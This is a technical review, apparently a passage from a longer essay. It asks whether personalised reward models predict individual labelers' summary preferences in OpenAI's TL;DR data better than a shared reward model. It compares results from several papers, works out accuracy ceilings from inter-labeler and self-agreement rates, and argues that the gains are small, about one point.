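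LoRe's largest simulation also favored the method, because the simulated users had the same structure that LoRe assumes. Bose and colleagues created 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen chatbot users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. In the most diverse version, LoRe reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for a shared model.

Chen and colleagues simulated labelers with ideal points and found that using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. But the extra prototypes could make predictions worse when there were too few comparisons per labeler.

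## Do personalised reward models predict these labelers better than a shared one?

Personalised reward models predict the real choices of OpenAI's labelers only slightly better than a well-trained shared model, if at all. Their accuracy is about 0 to 1 percentage point higher. One paper reported a lead of almost 6 points, but its shared model was weak. The lead nearly vanished when other researchers ran almost the same test with a stronger shared model.

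Similar preferences or weak methods could each explain so small a gain, but they imply very different limits on what personalisation could achieve.

### What a personalised model could gain

Two labelers chose the same summary 72% of the time. Suppose labelers fall into two equally large groups with fixed tastes, and each labeler always chooses consistently. Two random labelers would agree on every pair where the groups agree, and on half of the remaining pairs, because half the time they would be in the same group. For total agreement to be 72%, the groups would have to agree on 44% of pairs and differ on 56%. A shared model could then predict at most 72% of choices, while a model given each labeler's group could predict all of them.

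Now suppose the labelers have no lasting differences and all pairs are equally hard. On every pair, each labeler picks the more popular summary 83.2% of the time and picks the other by mistake the rest of the time. Agreement is again 72%, but knowing who is judging doesn't help predict the choice, so a personalised model and a shared one can each be at most 83.2% accurate.

| | Two groups with fixed tastes | Random error only |
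|---|---|---|
| Two labelers agree | 72% | 72% |
| A labeler repeats their own earlier choice | 100% | 72% |
| Best shared model | 72% | 83.2% |
| Best personalised model | 100% | 83.2% |

The second row separates the two cases. A labeler's rate of agreement with their own earlier choices limits a personalised model in the same way that agreement between people limits a shared one. For labeler $u$ and a given pair, let $m_u$ be the margin by which $u$ would favor one summary over many repetitions, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always the same choice). With bars for averages over labelers and pairs, self-agreement $S$ and the personalised ceiling $C_P$ are

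$$S = \frac{1 + \overline{m_u^2}}{2}, \qquad C_P = \frac{1 + \overline{m_u}}{2}, \qquad S \;\le\; C_P \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2S - 1}}{2}$$

Self-agreement can't be lower than agreement between labelers on the same pairs, apart from sampling error. The gap between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between labelers. If a choice counts as +1 or −1, disagreement about the same pair makes up 56% of the variance in choices. Lasting differences contribute $2(S - 0.72)$ of that 0.56, and each labeler's own inconsistency contributes $2(1 - S)$, where $S$ is the self-agreement rate and 0.72 is the rate of agreement between labelers.

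| Self-agreement | Personalised ceiling | Variance from lasting differences | Variance from inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 72% to 83.2%, same as shared | 0% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% to 88.7% | 16% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% to 94.7% | 36% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 56% | 0% |

If any labelers judged the same comparison twice, the released files would contain two records with the same worker ID, post and summaries. A search for these repeats would have to exclude accidental copies of a single record, which would look like perfect self-agreement. Knowing the time between the two judgments would also help interpret them, because a labeler who remembers an earlier choice may repeat it.

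Repeated comparisons on another task are a poor substitute for repeats on TL;DR. Participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment agreed with themselves 68.0% of the time, which is less often than OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another. Probably either the chatbot answers they compared were harder to tell apart than the TL;DR summaries, or they were less careful than OpenAI's labelers.

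Comparisons that several labelers judged could partly test whether disagreement comes from differing tastes or random error. If labelers formed two equal groups with different tastes, those in the same group would always agree, and those in different groups would agree only 44% of the time. With random error alone, every pair of labelers would agree about 72% of the time. But the rates would also be close to 72% if each labeler had tastes that nobody else shared. Distinguishing such tastes from mistakes would require labelers to judge the same comparisons more than once.

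### Ten labelers with thousands of comparisons each

The simulation with invented length preferences comes from a later version of *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. The first version fine-tuned GPT-J on the real choices of the same ten labelers, about 2,300 comparisons each. The test set had 4,921 other comparisons by those ten labelers and 11,373 by labelers not in the training data.

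Chen and colleagues later tested PAL, their ideal-point method, on the same selection of data. With one prototype, PAL gives every labeler the same ideal summary, so it is a shared model.

| Model | Seen labelers | Unseen labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Reward model with labeler embeddings | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| P-DPO | 61.3% | 62.0% |
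| PAL, one prototype | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| PAL, five prototypes | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| PAL, ten prototypes | 59.5% | 59.2% |

The reward model with labeler embeddings beat the shared model by 1.5 points on seen labelers and by the same amount on unseen labelers, for whom it used only the common embedding. P-DPO's gains were 0.9 points on seen labelers and 1.0 on unseen ones. Knowledge of individual labelers can't explain these gains, because they were just as large on unseen labelers. They may come from some other change in training, or from chance, since the standard error of each accuracy on seen labelers is about 0.7 points.

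The worker ID may even have reduced accuracy. When the researchers trained the reward model only with the worker ID, accuracy on seen labelers fell to 58.6%, below the shared model's 60.3%. A separate embedding for each labeler apparently gave the model more ways to fit noise in the training data.

PAL's results are similar. Going from one prototype to five added 0.4 points on seen labelers and 0.3 on unseen ones, and ten prototypes did no better than five. Chen and colleagues also tried every number of prototypes from one to ten in a test that was not limited to ten labelers. Overall accuracy stayed between 61.3% and 61.5%, and one prototype did as well as most of the other settings.

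That wider test also shows why accuracy on seen and unseen labelers should be compared with care. With one prototype, PAL scored 60.9% on seen labelers and 64.1% on unseen ones. A single prototype can't capture differences between labelers, so the unseen labelers' comparisons must have been easier to predict.

In a simulation that gave the same ten labelers invented preferences, P-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 32 points with nearly the same number of comparisons. The two experiments used different training settings, including two passes through the data in the simulation and one for the real choices. That probably matters little, because accuracy in the simulation stopped improving before the end of the first pass. So P-DPO would probably have found any strong, simple differences between the real labelers, such as opposite preferences about length.

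The experiment might have missed subtler differences between labelers. All of these models scored about 60%, whereas OpenAI's 6.7B reward model scored about 70% on pairs from a single imitation-trained policy. The test pairs were different, but the gap suggests that these models missed much of what labelers have in common, which would make them poor at detecting how labelers differ.

### Forty labelers with a hundred comparisons each

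Bose and colleagues reported much larger gains for LoRe in the test with 20 seen and 20 unseen labelers. Cai and colleagues later reran LoRe and a shared model in nearly the same test, alongside their own method, Meta Reward Modeling.

Both papers also include VPL, which converts a labeler's past choices into an embedding for the reward model. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 40 labelers.

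| Model | Bose, 100 per labeler | Cai, 100 per labeler | Bose, 150 per labeler | Cai, 150 per labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, no further training | 56.8% | 62.6% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| Shared model | 60.0% | 67.8% | 63.7% | 68.1% |
| VPL | 62.9% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 64.5% | about 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 68.3% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 68.8% | not tested | 69.3% |

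(Cai and colleagues print 64.5% for PAL with 100 comparisons per labeler. This must be a mistake, because they also give 65.8% for seen labelers and 65.9% for unseen ones.)

With 100 comparisons per labeler, LoRe was 5.6 points more accurate than the shared model in Bose and colleagues' experiment, but only 0.5 points more accurate in Cai and colleagues' later one. The gap shrank because the shared model's accuracy rose by almost 8 points between the two experiments, while LoRe's rose by less. VPL and PAL were more accurate than the shared model in the first experiment but less accurate in the second.

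The accuracies in the two papers aren't directly comparable. Without any training on these labelers, the Skywork model scored almost 6 points higher in the later paper. Both teams appear to have used the same version, so they probably formatted the text differently or tested on different comparisons. The gaps between models within each paper are more informative, because those models were tested the same way.

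Bose and colleagues' results suggest that their shared model was poorly trained. It gained 3.7 points when the training data grew by half, from 2,000 comparisons to 3,000. Cai and colleagues' shared model gained 0.3 points from the same extra data, and OpenAI's reward models gained about 1.1 points when their training data doubled.

Overfitting is one possible cause. The shared model has 4,096 trainable weights, so with 2,000 comparisons it can reproduce nearly every training choice, including mistakes. Its accuracy then depends heavily on when training stops. LoRe has even more weights and could overfit too, but Bose and colleagues tuned its number of reward functions on held-out data, which may have limited the overfitting.

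The two papers also disagree on PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations. LoRe beat the shared model by 8.5 points in Bose and colleagues' paper but trailed it by 1.4 points in Cai and colleagues'. The unusually large gain on Reddit summaries was therefore not an isolated result, and the baseline probably explains more of the difference between the papers than the labelers do.

### The remaining point

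Meta Reward Modeling beat Cai and colleagues' shared model by 1.0 point with 100 comparisons per labeler and by 1.2 points with 150. Their headline results are higher, at 69.6% and 69.7%, but use features from a newer version of Skywork, which was already 1.8 points more accurate than the old one without further training. Since the shared model apparently uses the old features, only the gains of 1.0 and 1.2 points can be credited to the method.

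The way the labelers were divided probably doesn't explain these gains. Cai and colleagues averaged over 20 random divisions, and the results varied by less than a point between divisions. But every division used the same 40 people, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether another group of labelers would show the same gain.

A personalised reward model can gain one percentage point of accuracy from very little information about a labeler. Suppose that on 2.5% of pairs, a labeler prefers the less popular summary 70% of the time. A model that switches from the more popular summary to the less popular one on those pairs raises its expected accuracy on them from 30% to 70%, which adds one point overall.

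Even this small gain may not all come from personalisation. Cai and colleagues varied the number of shared reward functions and found a slight improvement from one to two, then almost none from adding more. With a single function, a labeler's weight only scales the scores, so as long as the weight is positive, every labeler gets the same ranking and the model is in effect a shared one. If that version does nearly as well, much of the method's lead must come from how it trains the reward functions.

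Bose and colleagues also found that LoRe's accuracy on unseen labelers rose steadily with the number of comparisons from each labeler, and Cai and colleagues found the same for their method. LoRe has to estimate a new labeler's weights from nothing, so its estimate is poor with few comparisons and would improve with more even if the right weights were the same for everybody. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that labelers have personal tastes.

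A simple control would be to adapt the model using 50 comparisons from a different labeler, then test it on the original one. If accuracy were about the same as with the original labeler's own comparisons, those comparisons would have improved the model's predictions about summaries in general. If accuracy fell, the model had learned something about that particular labeler.

The shared model was 67.8% accurate both on the labelers it had trained on and on the others. This is only weak evidence that the labelers have similar preferences. Two random halves of a workforce with mixed preferences would contain about the same mixture, so a compromise that suits one half would also suit the other.

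### Sorting labelers into groups

Park and colleagues proposed training one reward model for each group of similar labelers. They note that separate models can fit different preferences, but each one learns from fewer comparisons. OpenAI found that halving the training data lowers a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so with two equal groups, fitting each group's preferences has to raise accuracy by at least that much to be worthwhile.

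Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested personalisation with 21 of OpenAI's labelers and GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They learned an embedding for each labeler, used the embeddings to split the labelers into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The shared model predicted the labeler's choice 52.1% of the time, and the two group models 53.2% and 52.7%.

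All three models scored close to chance, and lower than always choosing the longer summary did on OpenAI's test pairs. The paper doesn't give the shared model's accuracy on each group separately, so the group models may have gained a point because they fit their groups better or because one group's comparisons were easier.

The embeddings are not evidence of groups of like-minded labelers, although Shashidhar and colleagues interpret similarities between them that way. With 8 numbers per labeler, the researchers list seven pairs of people whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 or below −0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for opposites.) The 21 labelers form 210 pairs, and random lists of 8 numbers would produce about seven such values. When the researchers used 16 numbers instead, they listed different pairs as similar, and the similarities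 were weaker.

### Why the gains are so small

Too little data per labeler may partly explain why personalised models gain so little over a shared one, especially in the tests with 50 to 150 comparisons per labeler. It can't be the whole explanation, because personalising didn't help in the experiments with 2,300 comparisons per labeler either. In Cai and colleagues' test, going from 100 to 150 comparisons per seen labeler barely changed the gain over the shared model.

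The features may be a more serious limitation. LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling and PAL all use a fixed numerical description of each summary from an existing model. Skywork was trained to predict which answers people in general prefer, so its descriptions may contain little information about the qualities on which people differ. The embedding model behind PAL was not trained on preferences. Fine-tuning GPT-J avoided the limits of fixed features and still produced no gain specific to the seen labelers, but that model was not very accurate to begin with.

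Chen and colleagues blame the way OpenAI collected the data. They argue that labels collected under a strict rubric mostly reflect its criteria, not the labelers' own preferences. Firing labelers who often disagreed with the researchers and collecting most of the comparisons from a small number of people would also have removed differences between labelers.

This is a plausible account, although OpenAI left the trade-offs between qualities to the labelers, so some differences in taste could have survived.

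Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a dataset in which personal criteria always decide which of two answers is better. They took questions from real users, along with a list of what each user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's criteria and one to avoid them. Human annotators who could see the criteria rated how well each answer met them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were between 4.8 and 4.9 for the answers written to meet the criteria and about 1.5 for the others.

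With no information about the user, the best model tested picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute much of this to overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful in general. Still, about a quarter of the answers depended on information that a shared model didn't have, and someone who could read the criteria would rarely be unsure which answer was right.

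OpenAI's data has no such list of criteria, so a model has to infer what a labeler values from choices that also contain mistakes, on pairs where most people may see little difference. When Ma and colleagues adapted PAL to their dataset, which has only one question per user, PAL scored 49% to 51%. Even large personal differences are hard to learn without enough information about each person.

Labelers can also differ in ways that personalisation can't use to improve accuracy. In the GPT-J experiment, the shared reward model's accuracy varied across the ten seen labelers with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points if each labeler had the same number of test comparisons. So some labelers were probably more predictable than others, because they were more careful or had easier pairs. If a labeler is careless, a personalised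 model should predict their choices with less confidence, but it should still pick the same summaries.

Much of the 28% disagreement most likely comes from close pairs and individual mistakes, with only small differences in taste remaining after OpenAI's training. Those differences could be somewhat larger than they appear if the models tested were too weak or used unsuitable features. A personalised model would have almost nothing left to learn if self-agreement were close to 72%, whereas self-agreement of 90% would mean that these labelers have strong and lasting preferences that every method so far has missed.
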